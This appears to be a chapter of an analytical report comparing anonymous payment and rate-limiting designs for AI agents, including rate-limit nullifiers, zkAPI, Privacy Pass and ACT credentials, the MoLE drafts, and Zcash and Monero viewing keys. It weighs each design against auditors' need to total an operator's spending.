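The server receives x, y and a nullifier, which is a hash of a. On a graph, the formula is a straight line with slope a that crosses the vertical axis at k. Each request gives the server one point on the line. Many lines pass through any single point, so it takes a second point on the same line to identify it.

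For a small example, suppose we take the remainder after dividing by 97 in every calculation, the key is 42, and the ticket's slope is 13. The first request hashes to 5. The user computes 42 + 13 × 5 = 107, which leaves a remainder of 10, and the server gets the point (5, 10). The server can't work out the key from this point alone, because every possible key from 0 to 96 fits the point with some slope.

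Now the user spends the same ticket on a different request, which hashes to 9. The result is 42 + 13 × 9 = 159, or 62 after subtracting 97. Both requests have the same nullifier, so the server can use (5, 10) and (9, 62) as two points on one line. The slope is (62 − 10) ÷ (9 − 5) = 13. The key is then 10 − 13 × 5 = −55, which is 42 after adding 97.

An honest user would have taken a new ticket for the second request. If its slope were 20, the server would have received (9, 28) with a different nullifier and would have had no reason to pair it with the first point. A line through the two points would give a key of 36, which is wrong. Sending exactly the same request twice produces the same point, so an agent can retry after a dropped connection without losing its deposit.

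Anyone who presents the secret key to the contract can claim D. Nobody has to judge the case or learn the user's name, so the penalty for this one offence is impartial and takes very little effort to enforce.

But customers know their own keys, so two participants in Crapis and Buterin's discussion worried that a customer could incur the penalty deliberately and recover the deposit before the provider had collected what it was owed. One possible remedy is to hold the deposit for a while so that the provider can dispute the claim. One of the two, who had worked on payment systems for Bitcoin's Lightning network, doubted that a rate-limiting mechanism is also a good way to handle payments.

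### A second deposit for breaches of policy

The arithmetic detects only double use of a ticket. Someone can use a ticket correctly and still ask a model for instructions to build a weapon, so Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, S, which they call the policy stake.

If the server decides that a request broke its rules, it sends the request's nullifier to the contract, which burns S by sending it to an address from which nobody can recover it. If the server could keep the money, it would profit from every false accusation, and a larger deposit would increase the temptation. This is why the design includes S instead of just a larger D.

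The blockchain records each burn with its nullifier, so the public can audit how often a server burns stakes. If a server burned ten stakes in March and a thousand in April, people could ask why. Most schemes for monitoring agents neglect this kind of oversight of the provider by outsiders.

But they would have trouble telling whether the burns were fair. The server may attach a reason or a hash of its evidence but doesn't have to. The public can't learn anything from a hash until someone produces the original evidence, and publishing that would expose what the user wrote. The burn also removes only one motive for false accusations. A provider that dislikes a topic can still punish people for raising it, without losing anything. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup*, Buterin suggests that an AI model agreed on in advance could apply the rules, so users would at least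 know what kind of judge they were getting.

The proposal doesn't explain how the contract finds the stake it must burn, since the nullifier it receives is supposed to reveal nothing about whose ticket it was. Crapis and Buterin write that the user's identity stays hidden throughout. But if the contract can find the right stake, burning it will presumably show everyone which deposit was behind the offending request, and that deposit came from a public address.

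### What an overseer can still count

Suppose the supplier in the $450 example sold its licences this way. The price is fixed, so there are no refunds, and an operator who deposits $450,000 gets exactly 1,000 tickets. The supplier receives 1,000 valid requests with 1,000 different nullifiers and can't tell how many customers sent them.

The blockchain is more informative because deposits are public, so an overseer could see $450,000 arrive from one address. But the deposit limits how much the operator can spend without showing when they spend it. The $10,000 rule applies to payments in a single week, and the operator might use the tickets over a year or reclaim part of the money. If each of the 50 instances registers separately, the overseer sees 50 deposits of $9,000 and is no better off than with 50 separate wallets.

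Deposits also show roughly where the money is going. *PrivateX402*, a rival design for paying many agents from one deposit, points out that usage credits generally require a separate deposit for each independent provider. An overseer could therefore see that an address had set aside $20,000 for one provider and $500 for another.

Some participants saw this as a defect. One noted that a deposit reveals that an address's owner uses a private AI service, even before the owner sends a request, and that an exchange's customer records may link the address to a name. If few people are depositing and a burst of requests follows within minutes, an observer can guess who sent them. The participant suggested hiding the deposits too, which would improve privacy but leave an overseer without the scheme's only totals for individual payers.

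The policy stake doesn't fill the gap, because the server can use it only against a request that breaks a rule by itself. None of the 1,000 licence purchases breaks a rule individually. Only their total does, and the server has no nullifier for a total. The same is true of other misuse spread over many requests that are each harmless.

The server still reads every prompt. It can count how many requests in a week were about a certain chemical, and it may detect a sudden rise. But it can't distinguish one person asking 300 times from 300 people asking once each, and the two call for very different responses.

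This limitation follows from the scheme's purpose. A provider can notice that one customer has made a series of worrying requests only if it knows they came from the same customer, and that knowledge would also let it connect the dissident to the restaurant. An improved policy stake couldn't make the first possible without the second.

### Linking the requests again

Much of the discussion was about whether the scheme would keep requests unlinkable in practice. Omar Espejel, a former machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in reply to Crapis and Buterin that, whatever the payment system hides, a server running a model can still record how long each answer is, how long the first word takes to appear and how fast the rest follows. He expected ordinary clustering software to be able to sort these measurements by user over many requests.

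Espejel's best evidence was a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running AI models. vLLM stored the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reused them when another prompt began the same way, so the second prompt got a faster answer. An observer could time the answers to tell whether two requests shared a beginning only eight tokens (words or parts of words) long. The test scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The developers fixed the flaw, but Espejel thought that any server with a shared store of results would leak in a similar way unless someone prevented it.

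Espejel suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, each at a flat price. Requests of the same size would then look the same on the bill, and the server could pad its answers to make their timing similar. Users would waste perhaps 20% to 40% of what they paid for. Flat prices would also remove the need to trust the server's report of the actual cost, which an anonymous user under the refund system can't dispute without giving up anonymity.

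One of the designers replied that the waste would be far greater, perhaps a hundredfold. Some requests need a hundred tokens of reasoning and others a hundred thousand, and the user often can't tell which in advance. The designer's own requests to a commercial model cost about a cent on average, but the account had to hold more than $5 before the service would accept a request.

The same designer mostly conceded that requests could be re-linked. The design had assumed a go-between that users can't trust at all, which passes their prompts to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Privacy would also require at least a mixnet, which relays messages so that the recipient can't tell where they came from, and a small model on the user's own machine to remove personal details from prompts. Even then, the provider might link 80% of a user's requests by content and timing, while the other 20%, perhaps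 on a different subject, would stay anonymous.

That is a reasonable defence for the dissident if the dangerous question is in the 20%. It works less well for someone who discusses one illness in every conversation, because the prompts can be linked by their subject. Another developer in the discussion, whose company lets users pay once from a wallet and then stay logged in, argued that these traces identify a user better than a wallet address does. On this view, the cryptography guards against identification that running the model already makes possible.

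Re-linking payments doesn't do much for oversight either. A provider profiling its customers can tolerate wrong guesses because they do it little harm. An overseer accusing an operator of exceeding $10,000 needs to show that the payments came from the same operator, and similar timing is weak evidence when thousands of agents run the same software. A partial failure of anonymity could therefore harm users without giving auditors reliable evidence.

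Espejel also found a plain mistake. In the original scheme, each proof has to check every refund the user has ever received, so the work grows with use. Crapis had added a variant that keeps the refunds as one total under homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add a new refund without being able to read the total. The server then signs the new total and returns it.

The user had to send this encrypted total with the next request, which let the server link the two. The server couldn't read the total, but it could recognise the string because it had signed it one request earlier. Espejel wrote a short simulation that recovered each user's entire chain of requests from the server's log. Crapis amended the variant so that the user re-randomises the encrypted total before sending it, which changes the string but not the total it encrypts. Crapis also removed the option of sending several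 requests at once, pending more work.

So the first version of the variant would have given the provider the complete profile that the scheme was supposed to prevent, with no sign to the user that anything was wrong, even though the encryption worked and the proofs were valid.

### Identity checks

One participant thought that know-your-customer rules would prevent OpenAI from adopting the scheme, and that society would not tolerate anonymous agents selling services to each other. Another asked how providers would handle W-9s, the American forms on which people give their taxpayer numbers.

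The tax question is easier to answer, because a W-9 normally identifies whoever receives a payment, and only the payer is anonymous in this scheme. The point about customer checks is probably too broad, since a company that sells answers from its own model isn't obviously one of the financial firms required to make them. A go-between that takes deposits and pays AI companies on its customers' behalf is harder to classify. Either way, providers can choose to require identification even where the law doesn't.

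Other participants responded to these objections. One didn't expect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to adopt the scheme soon, but hoped that small providers that advertise privacy would adopt it first and that the large ones would follow to avoid losing customers. Another suggested that users could prove their money was clean without revealing who they were. Buterin similarly says in the interview *Vitalik on Ethereum's Role in the AI Agent Era* (2026) that for most dealings people should prove only the facts that matter, such as their reputation or the source of their funds. A proof of where the $450,000 came from would not show an overseer how much of it the operator had spent in a week.

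### From proposal to zkAPI

Developers of a network called Zeko demonstrated the first working version that the discussion mentions. They left out the rate limits and penalties, which would have made the proofs slower and more complex. Others have tried to combine metering and privacy in different ways, including with anonymous credit tokens, which are described in a working draft at the internet standards body IETF (2026).

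On 1 October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation launched its own system, zkAPI, for use with real money. *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026) describes how it works. The user deposits ether (Ethereum's own currency) or USDC with a contract, and software on the user's device proves that some deposit backs a request. A zkAPI server checks the proof and issues a temporary API key with a spending cap. The user sends prompts straight to the AI provider with that key. When the key expires, the server deducts the user's spending from the hidden balance.

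zkAPI may have dropped the penalties in the February proposal. Thompson (2026) writes in *Ethereum’s zkAPI Brings Private Payments to the AI Economy* that a repeated nullifier in zkAPI reveals only that somebody tried to spend the same balance twice. In the February proposal, it would have revealed the user's secret key and cost them the deposit. Thompson doesn't mention a policy stake either. If this description is complete, zkAPI blocks double spending but doesn't punish it, and leaves providers to police content. They remain free to keep logs, monitor abuse or ask for identification.

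Thompson calls the system experimental and warns that network addresses, timing and the contents of prompts can still reveal users' identities. Later in October, Buterin described a personal set-up for agents. It adds network anonymity and local handling of prompts to zkAPI, according to Faridi (2026), *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents*.

The temporary keys matter more to an overseer than any of this. In the proposal every request stands alone, but in zkAPI all the prompts sent with one key arrive at the provider together, so the provider can presumably connect them. The Open Anonymity Project, the foundation's partner in the project, similarly gives each session of its *oa-chat* a new key, so that nobody can link one session to another. A provider might therefore notice a worrying series of questions within one session, or within one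 key's spending cap. If the cap were $9,000, the supplier in the licence example could see that 20 payments of $450 belonged together, but could not connect them with the other 980.

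## The case for anonymous credentials that limit how much an agent can do

A company that sells AI answers can ask anonymous customers for a deposit. Most websites are free to visit, so their owners hold no deposit, but an agent can still use a lot of their computing power. The owners mainly want each agent to stay within a limit, such as a hundred requests an hour. Engineers at Cloudflare, Mozilla and Google think a website can enforce such a limit without knowing who each agent belongs to.

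### Limits without names

In Cloudflare's example, someone asks an agent to order a pizza. A person would need five clicks, about ten seconds apart, but an agent might send all five requests within a second. One such agent does no harm, but thousands might, especially if attackers run some of them. The site's owner can slow everyone down or try to identify the culprits by their network addresses and browser settings. These clues are unreliable, especially for people who use a VPN, which hides their network address, and for agents that share a platform.

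Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, argues that the better people protect their privacy, the more they look like bots. Someone who shops through a VPN runs into block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. Bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster than people do, so many sites ask for an email address or a login instead, which companies can use to track people from site to site.

Device makers have tried to solve the problem with hardware that certifies the software running on it. Google proposed such a system, Web Environment Integrity, and abandoned it in 2023. Apple has used a less restrictive version since 2022. Jackson accepts that Apple's tokens are private and that their use has shown rate limits to be effective, but objects that the manufacturer decides which software is acceptable. Google's plan would have let websites admit only approved browsers, making it almost impossible to launch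 a new one.

Websites could also require every bot to identify itself. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, object that a site could then block the bots it disliked. A housing site could block a bot that tests it for discrimination, a shop could block a price-comparison service, and a government site could block a bot that tracks law enforcement. Identifying agents makes them easier to oversee, but it can hinder the ones that help people oversee companies and governments.

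Jackson's alternative is to limit how much each visitor can do, since bots do their damage by working at a scale no human could. If a site knew that every visitor was under a limit, it wouldn't need their names. But the limit has to depend on something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription, or an attacker could switch to a new identity whenever the old one reached its limit. The difficulty is letting a website rely on someone's subscription without finding out what they subscribe to.

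### From tokens to credentials

The simplest version uses Privacy Pass. An issuer blindly signs one-time tokens for the agent, which hands one over with each request. If the AI platform lets each user collect 100 tokens an hour, no user can make more than 100 requests an hour. The platform has a reason to be strict, because the issuer could stop trusting it if it set the limit too high.

Cloudflare finds three faults with this:

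- For each token, the agent and the issuer send each other 256 bytes, so 1,000 requests add about 500 kilobytes of traffic.
- An agent can't safely use the same token at two websites, because the websites could compare notes and discover that they had the same visitor. The platform therefore can't issue one batch that is good for 100 requests at every site.
- Nobody can withdraw a token. A website that catches an attacker can refuse the offending request, but the attacker can go on using the other 99 tokens.

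Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) fix the first two problems. The issuer provides a single credential, and the agent's software derives the one-time tokens from it, up to a limit that the issuer chose. Yun and Wood's (2025) draft specification, in *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*, ties each use to the user's secrets and to public information such as the website's name, so that nobody can link it to the other uses. One credential then allows 100 requests at each site, and the agent can send several at once. But the issuer still fixes the limit in advance, so a website can't lower it when an agent misbehaves.

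Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) replace the fixed number with a counter that the website can change. The website has to be able to lower the counter without reading it, because it could use a visible counter to track a customer. If the agent showed its counter at each visit, the website could lower it by one and sign a new credential. But it could also give one customer an unusual value, such as 7,341, and watch for 7,340 to turn up.

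### Lowering a counter without reading it

Schlesinger and Katz (2025), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, put the balance in a commitment. Their commitment uses arithmetic rather than a hash, so that a website can do sums with the hidden value. In a version with small numbers, where we keep only the remainder after division by 97, the formula might be

commitment = 5 × balance + 11 × mask

Suppose an agent has 20 credits and wants to spend 3. Its software works out the new balance, 17, and picks a random mask, 33. It computes 5 × 17 + 11 × 33 = 448, which leaves a remainder of 60. It sends the website 60, the nullifier from its old credential, and a zero-knowledge proof that the website signed the old credential, that the balance used to compute 60 is the old balance minus 3, and that this new balance isn't negative. If the proof is valid and the nullifier is new, the website signs 60, and the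 agent has a new credential worth 17 credits.

The website can't work out that the balance is 17, because a balance of 50 with a mask of 18 also gives 60, and so does every other balance with some mask. But it can still change the balance. To take away another 10 credits, it subtracts 5 × 10 = 50 from the 60 and signs the result. That result, 10, is the commitment for a balance of 7 with the same mask. To add credits, the website adds to the commitment instead. On the next visit, the agent's software proves that it has a signed commitment without showing it, so the website has no number to recognise.

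With numbers this small, the agent could cheat by claiming that its 60 stood for a balance of 50. In the real scheme, nobody can feasibly find a second balance that fits. A real commitment also contains the nullifier for the next visit. If an agent uses a nullifier twice, the website refuses the second request, whereas reusing a rate-limit nullifier in Crapis and Buterin's scheme would expose the user's secret key.

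An agent using an ACT credential has to wait for a new one after each request before it can make another. Fifty copies of an agent would therefore have to take turns with one ACT credential or have one each, while they could share an ARC credential. Only someone with the issuer's private key can check either kind, which limits their commercial use. Cloudflare says that a credential it issued would work only at websites that use Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

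### Anchors and Moderators

In May 2026 Cloudflare hosted a workshop in London on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a plan to make such credentials work across the web. Its participants prioritized sparing people repeated checks. Schlesinger (2026), a Google engineer, reported that they also wanted to spare AI agents in browsers, which they regarded as acting for the user as a browser does. Microsoft is also helping to develop PACT, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) names Shopify as another contributor.

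The workshop led to a design called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements, or MoLE. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, divide the work between two parties. An Anchor already has some relationship with the user and vouches for them. A Moderator decides who may use a website, and may be the website itself or a service that many websites share. Suppose the Anchor is a VPN company and the website is a ticket shop. The system then has three stages, which the draft calls flows:

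- Endorsement: the VPN company gives a subscriber's software one or more Endorsements, which are tokens that say, in effect, "we know this person".
- Redeem and issue: on the first visit to the ticket shop, the software spends an Endorsement, and the Moderator issues a Credential in return. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts vouched for the visitor, but not which one. It won't accept the same Endorsement again.
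- Presentation: on each visit, the software shows that the Credential's hidden state passes a test set by the Moderator, such as having at least five credits left. The Moderator learns only whether the answer is yes or no, and can send back an updated Credential.

The design hides the Anchor because its name would reveal something about the visitor, such as where they have an account. The drawback, as Jackson explains, is that the Moderator can't give visitors with a demanding Anchor a larger allowance at the start. Everyone begins with an allowance suited to the weakest Anchor on the list and earns more by behaving well.

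Schlesinger and colleagues want a user's dealings to stay unlinkable even if Anchors and Moderators pool everything they know. They also want protection against future quantum computers, since someone could record today's exchanges and analyse them years later. They don't claim to deal with network addresses or timing.

### Penalties without recognition

An agent has to get a new Credential from the Moderator after each use, so the Moderator can punish an agent that it won't be able to recognise later. If a request looks like part of an attack, the Moderator can lower the balance in the replacement or send no replacement. When the agent returns the next day, the Moderator can't tell that the agent has been there before, but the Credential fails the test. In effect, each agent carries a score for its own conduct, which it can't alter and the website can't read.

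This works only if the Moderator notices the offence in time. *MoLE Protocols*, a companion draft (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), defines an update as an adjustment "returned in the same exchange". Suppose a website finds out a week later that a request which looked harmless was one step in a fraud. By then the website has already issued the replacement Credential and can't tell it apart from the others in circulation.

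*MoLE Protocols* describes three kinds of Credential, and only ACT guarantees that an update applies to the Credential the agent has just presented. Penalties are therefore less dependable with the other two, which use ordinary Privacy Pass tokens.

An agent can also use its user's own Credential. The Moderator can't tell from the Credential whether the user or the agent is visiting, so if the agent breaks the rules, the user's allowance shrinks, without the website learning who the user is. Jackson notes that where one Moderator serves many websites, misconduct at one reduces access at all of them. This gives users a good reason to supervise their agents, although it may be harsh on someone whose agent misbehaved without being told to. The penalty only affects access, so a shop that has lost money still doesn't know whom to recover it from.

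Alternatively, an agent's operator can run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents. Websites can then decide whether to accept that Anchor, and could keep agents' Credentials separate from people's.

All of this is still at the draft stage. The two MoLE drafts and a third, *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), date from 6 July 2026 and expire on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. They are individual proposals with no formal standing. The IETF has set up a mailing list to discuss MoLE, but the list isn't part of a working group. *MoLE Protocols* states that its protocols aren't final, and its privacy section is only a list of topics to cover. It also hasn't settled how ACT's operations for spending and refunding credits would carry out the yes-or-no test and the update.

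### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Rescorla and Barnes apply the same ideas to bots of every kind, including those that collect pages for search engines. In their example, Alice and Bob each register a bot with an Anchor, which might check that the owner is a registered company or charge $100. When one of the bots visits a website, the website's operator can tell that the Anchor has approved it, but not whether it is Alice's or Bob's. The operator normally knows which Anchor approved the bot, although the system can hide that too. The operator can set a different limit for each Anchor, but must treat all the bots from one Anchor alike.

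A website can use Rescorla and Barnes's system to limit how many requests a single bot makes, to admit only bots that meet some condition, such as paying for access, and to show bots different pages from the ones it shows people. Rescorla and Barnes openly state that the system doesn't support keeping a list of individual bots to admit or refuse, or auditing bots' behaviour.

They call these omissions "intentional rather than a deficiency". They want to limit the harm that bots do without making it easy for websites to discriminate against individual bots, and they conclude that controls that depend on knowing who committed the abuse are incompatible with anonymous authentication. The reasoning is sound but limited. To audit a bot, a website must be able to link its visits over time, and a housing site that can link visits can also find the bot that tests it for discrimination.

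Cloudflare already audits bots that identify themselves. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces a system that keeps checking whether they respect websites' wishes, including requests to slow down. Under anonymous authentication, websites can't build up a reputation for each bot in this way, so Rescorla and Barnes leave the Anchor to assess bots. But the Anchor, which knows the bots' owners, doesn't see what the bots do after they register, and the websites that see this conduct don't know whose it is.

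Rescorla and Barnes also list kinds of misuse that become harder to manage. Clients may collude to exceed their limits, a bot may collect several credentials if registration is cheap, and patterns such as credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on many accounts) become harder to detect. Websites can still use network addresses and their other existing defences. The current draft is dated 19 July 2026, expires on 20 January 2027, and opens with a disclaimer that it has not yet had much security analysis.

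### A cap instead of a history

Suppose the supplier in the $450 example used MoLE, accepted one Endorsement per operator each week, and allowed 22 purchases on each Credential. The operator could spend $9,900 a week, and the 23rd purchase would fail. Nobody could exceed $10,000 a week at this supplier, and no overseer would need to see anyone's total. For a rule that only forbids going over a limit, this is better than a record because it prevents the breach.

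The rule in the example, however, only requires a report. A credential that enforced the limit would prevent an operator with a good reason to buy 1,000 licences from doing so, and the overseer would get no report because no payments would exceed the limit.

The cap also depends on how many Endorsements each operator has. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, a user who has E Endorsements and can make X requests on each Credential before losing it can make X × E requests in all. If each of the 50 instances had its own Endorsement and could make 20 purchases, the operator could again make 1,000 purchases, for $450,000. An overseer would have to trust the Anchors to count operators rather than instances. Even then, several Anchors might each endorse the same operator, and the design prevents them from finding out whether it used all their Endorsements at the same supplier.

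Separate suppliers raise the same problem. If the operator spent $9,000 at each of 50 suppliers, each with its own Moderator, it would stay within every limit. A single Moderator for all 50 could enforce a shared limit. But this would give one company a lot of power, and Schlesinger and colleagues already worry that large Moderators will have an advantage because they see more behaviour.

An overseer investigating after the event would have very little evidence. The supplier would have a list of used nullifiers and, for each, a note that some Credential had passed the test. If one purchase later turned out to be fraudulent, the overseer could not use the list to find the same operator's other purchases. A reduced balance preserves a trace of past misconduct, but it doesn't show what the agent did, when, or to whom, and it is stored with the agent. A biased hiring agent like the one Chan and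 colleagues imagine would not even have a reduced balance, because none of its rejections would look wrong at the time.

Websites might still be able to estimate how much abuse comes through each Anchor. Jackson suggests that each user's software could submit an encrypted note of which Anchor it used, and that websites could combine the notes without learning anything about individuals. If AI platforms acted as Anchors for their own agents, an overseer could find out that one platform's agents caused far more trouble than another's, and could ask the first platform why. The MoLE architecture draft has only a one-line placeholder for its section on this.

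Part of the disagreement is about what accountability means. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system for limiting requests can be only two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable. For a website owner, cutting off an abuser's access is accountability enough. An auditor would also want to know what the abuser did and who should answer for it.

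Cloudflare argues that to protect a website, its owner needs to know visitors' intent and behaviour, not whether they are human. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) discusses how agents hide their users from websites. In November 2026, Cloudflare gave websites a Hashed User ID to help them follow behaviour more closely. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the ID lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

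A site has to recognise a hashed ID on later visits to keep an abuser out, so it can presumably link an honest user's visits as well, even though the ID isn't a name. A year earlier, Cloudflare had opposed extending Web Bot Auth to individual users, but it now wants websites to be able to hold the user behind an agent accountable as if that user had visited directly. A new coalition plans to take this work to standards bodies. Cloudflare's customers can already use the linkable ID, while the anonymous credentials in MoLE are still drafts.

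## The case for viewing keys handed over by the user

Anonymous credentials leave an overseer little to examine after a fraud except a list of used nullifiers. A private currency such as Zcash can keep a full, encrypted record of an account's payments. The account holder can let someone read it by handing over a viewing key, which gives no power to spend. Supporters think that payments should be private by default and that the account holder should decide who may look.

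Part of the argument for viewing keys is commercial. In *TACEO Merces Brings Confidential Payments to x402, the New Internet Payment Standard*, an announcement published in Financial IT, the privacy-technology company TACEO points out that a business whose agents each make thousands of x402 payments a day is exposing its operations to the public. Competitors can see which suppliers it uses, how often and at what cost. With a viewing key, the business could show this information to its auditor and nobody else.

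Electric Coin Company's *Explaining viewing keys* says that no central authority controls access to Zcash viewing keys, and that the only way to get one is from someone who holds it. So there doesn't have to be a central file like the one criminals bribed Coinbase's support staff to copy.

### What each Zcash key reveals

Zcash keeps private money as notes in shielded pools on a public ledger. Transfers within a pool hide the sender, receiver and amount. A note is like a banknote, but it can have any value and is made out to one address.

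Suppose an agent has a note worth $9,000 and owes a supplier $450. According to Zcash's protocol specification, the payment works roughly like this:

- The agent's software publishes the old note's nullifier, so that nobody can spend the note again.
- It creates a note for $450 addressed to the supplier and another for $8,550, the change, addressed to the agent's own account. It publishes a commitment to each.
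- It adds encrypted copies of the new notes' contents. The supplier's software tries its key on every new note on the ledger until it finds one that it can open.
- Zero-knowledge proofs and signatures show that the old note was real and that the amounts balance.

The public learns that a transaction took place and what fee the sender paid. How much anyone else learns depends on which key they have. The keys form a hierarchy in which anyone can compute a lower key from a higher one, but not the reverse.

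| Key | Payments received | Payments sent | Can it spend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending key | Amount, memo, receiving address | Amount, memo, recipient's address | Yes |
| Full viewing key | The same | The same | No |
| Incoming viewing key | The same | Nothing | No |

(A memo is an optional message that the sender attaches to a payment.)

A full viewing key lets its holder do three things, which *The complete key catalog* describes separately. The holder can decrypt notes that arrive in the account, decrypt the second encrypted copy that the sender's software normally attaches to each outgoing payment for the sender's own use, and compute the nullifiers of the account's notes to tell when the account has spent them. An incoming viewing key allows only the first.

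None of these keys reveals who sent a payment from another shielded account, because a note records the recipient's address and the amount but not the sender. A full viewing key therefore shows whom an account paid but not who paid it, unless the sender put a name in the memo. This suits an overseer checking a buyer, but an overseer with the supplier's key would find 1,000 receipts of $450 without knowing how many customers had sent them.

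Someone who saw $9,000 arrive in an account and then $8,550 return as change could work out that the account had spent $450. *Unified Addresses and Unified Viewing Keys* (Hopwood, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives change its own internal addresses, which an ordinary incoming key can't open. This lets a shop show a bookkeeper its takings without revealing what it spends.

For the same reason, incoming keys don't help in the licence example. An auditor who had one for each of the 50 instances would see money arrive in 50 accounts but none of the 1,000 purchases. The community guide ZecHub warns that in Zkool, a wallet that has accepted unified incoming keys since October 2026, the balance shown for such an account is everything it has ever received, not what is left.

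### Monero's view key

Monero gives each account a private view key that works much like Zcash's incoming key. Moneropedia's *View Key* explains that the key reveals every incoming transaction but can't reliably reveal outgoing ones, and that nobody should rely on the balance it shows. Monero's *How to make a view-only wallet* suggests using one to monitor donations to a fundraising campaign or to confirm that money has reached an offline wallet.

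THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains, ran into this limit in 2026, even though its members were cooperating and wanted to audit a shared Monero vault. They all have the vault's view key, so they can all see money arrive. Only the members that helped sign a withdrawal can see money leave, because signing gives them the vault's key images, which are Monero's nullifiers. The others can't tell the withdrawal from a stranger's transaction. But THORChain won't deduct a withdrawal from the vault's recorded balance until two-thirds of its active validators confirm it, and the software that was supposed to let the others do so was broken.

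A planned Monero upgrade called FCMP++ would add optional outgoing view keys. According to Monero's description, a chosen auditor could use one to see incoming and outgoing transfers without being able to spend. The upgrade would also reveal less to outsiders, because it would hide each payment among all the transactions in Monero's history instead of a group of 16.

### One payment, one account or one quarter

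An account holder doesn't always have to reveal a whole account. Zcash's developers also designed a payment disclosure, which proves that someone sent a particular payment to a shielded address. Electric Coin Company's *Selective Disclosure & Shielded Viewing Keys* describes a yoga studio owner who gives an accountant the viewing key to track all revenue, but shows the inventory employee only merchandise sales. Grigg's specification, *Zcash Payment Disclosures*, is still marked as a draft.

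Payment disclosures are useful in a dispute. If the supplier denied receiving one of the 1,000 payments, the operator could prove that payment and keep the other 999 private. But an auditor can't use disclosures to find a total, because the operator chooses which payments to disclose. An auditor who received proof of 22 payments would get a total of $9,900 and have no reason to think the limit had been broken.

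A viewing key can also reveal more than the auditor needs. One Zcash account can have many addresses that outsiders can't connect, but all of those addresses share the same viewing keys. ZecHub warns that a user who exports a unified incoming key for one address discloses what every address in the account receives. An auditor given a full key to check payments to one supplier can also see the account's payments to all the others.

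The user can't take the key back, either, and the recipient can copy it, pass it on or publish it. The user can only move the money to an account whose keys the recipient doesn't have, and the old key will still reveal the old account's history. When Zcash introduced a new shielded pool called Ironwood in 2026, viewing keys from the previous pool, Orchard, worked there too. An auditor can therefore keep following an account through an upgrade, even if the user wants to end that access.

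Hopwood and colleagues left room in the format of these keys for extra information, such as an expiry date. But the date only has an effect if software enforces it, because it doesn't change which notes the key can open.

Other designs can properly limit what a key reveals. Ethereum IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's task force on privacy for institutions, describes a scheme in which a wallet keeps a master viewing key and derives narrower ones from it for a period, an account or a set of transactions. In its example, a fund manager gives the compliance department a key that opens only the first quarter's trades. A regulator who later asks about one asset gets a key that shows only the fund's positions in that asset, at all dates. In a 2024 design document, Aztec, a privacy network built on Ethereum, planned separate viewing keys for each application.

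A key for a single week would suit the $10,000 rule well, since the auditor could add up that week's payments without seeing the rest of the year. The user could also refuse a key for the following week. But the auditor would keep the first week's records, because the time limit only restricts which records the key opens.

### Custodians, exchanges and accountants

Electric Coin Company describes three commercial uses of viewing keys. An exchange can put an incoming viewing key on an internet-connected computer to detect customers' deposits, and keep the spending key on more secure hardware. A custodian, which stores coins for other people, can give its auditor full viewing keys so the auditor can check its balances and past transactions. An exchange can also ask a customer depositing from a shielded address for that address's viewing key, and review the customer's transactions before accepting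 the deposit.

The custodian's audit is the easiest case because the custodian wants to prove that it has enough coins. Leaving out an account would make it appear to hold fewer coins than it does, so it has an incentive to disclose them all. An operator who may have broken a spending limit has an incentive to leave accounts out. The exchange is somewhere in between. It can check that the key accounts for a customer's deposit, but it can't tell which shielded accounts the money came from or whether the customer has other accounts.

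These examples are hypothetical, and there is little public evidence of anything like them in practice. In June 2026 someone working out how a small business could run on shielded Zcash asked the currency's community forum, *Is anyone actually using viewing keys for business accounting?* The questioner had found hardly any sign of it, few wallets that supported the keys well, and no tool that turned a key into a ledger or an income report that an accountant would recognise. One respondent agreed that the encryption was finished and that this "boring middle" was missing for regulators as well, but mentioned having built examples of reconciliation systems.

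A company called ZecFi Capital tried to make its reserves auditable in 2026, and described the attempt in another thread, *Shielded Viewing Keys*. It collected fees in another currency, converted them to Zcash and wanted anyone to be able to verify the total. Two wallets showed the deposits, but the viewing tool did not show them when the company entered its key. The most active helper in the thread thought the key was probably fine. The tool might have expected a different type of key, or might not have searched far enough back in the ledger.

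An auditor could easily misread such a blank screen, which may mean that no payments took place or that the auditor has the wrong key or poor software. The helper suggested testing the key in two independent viewers. That can take some setup, because Zallet, which replaced Zcash's original wallet software, can export a key to a whole account but can't import one.

### Fifty keys and forty-nine

Suppose that each of the 50 instances in the licence example has its own Zcash account, and the operator gives an auditor all 50 full viewing keys. The auditor can then find the 1,000 payments, their dates and the supplier's address, and calculate that the payments total $450,000. The keys reveal each account's whole history, so the auditor can also investigate new questions later. The search takes some computing because the software has to try every key on every note, and a failed attempt takes about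 as much work as a successful one.

If the operator provides only 49 keys, the auditor finds 980 payments worth $441,000. Those records may contain no sign of the other 20 payments. The omission hardly matters here, because $441,000 is still 44 times the limit. But an auditor who received only one key would see $9,000 in payments and no breach.

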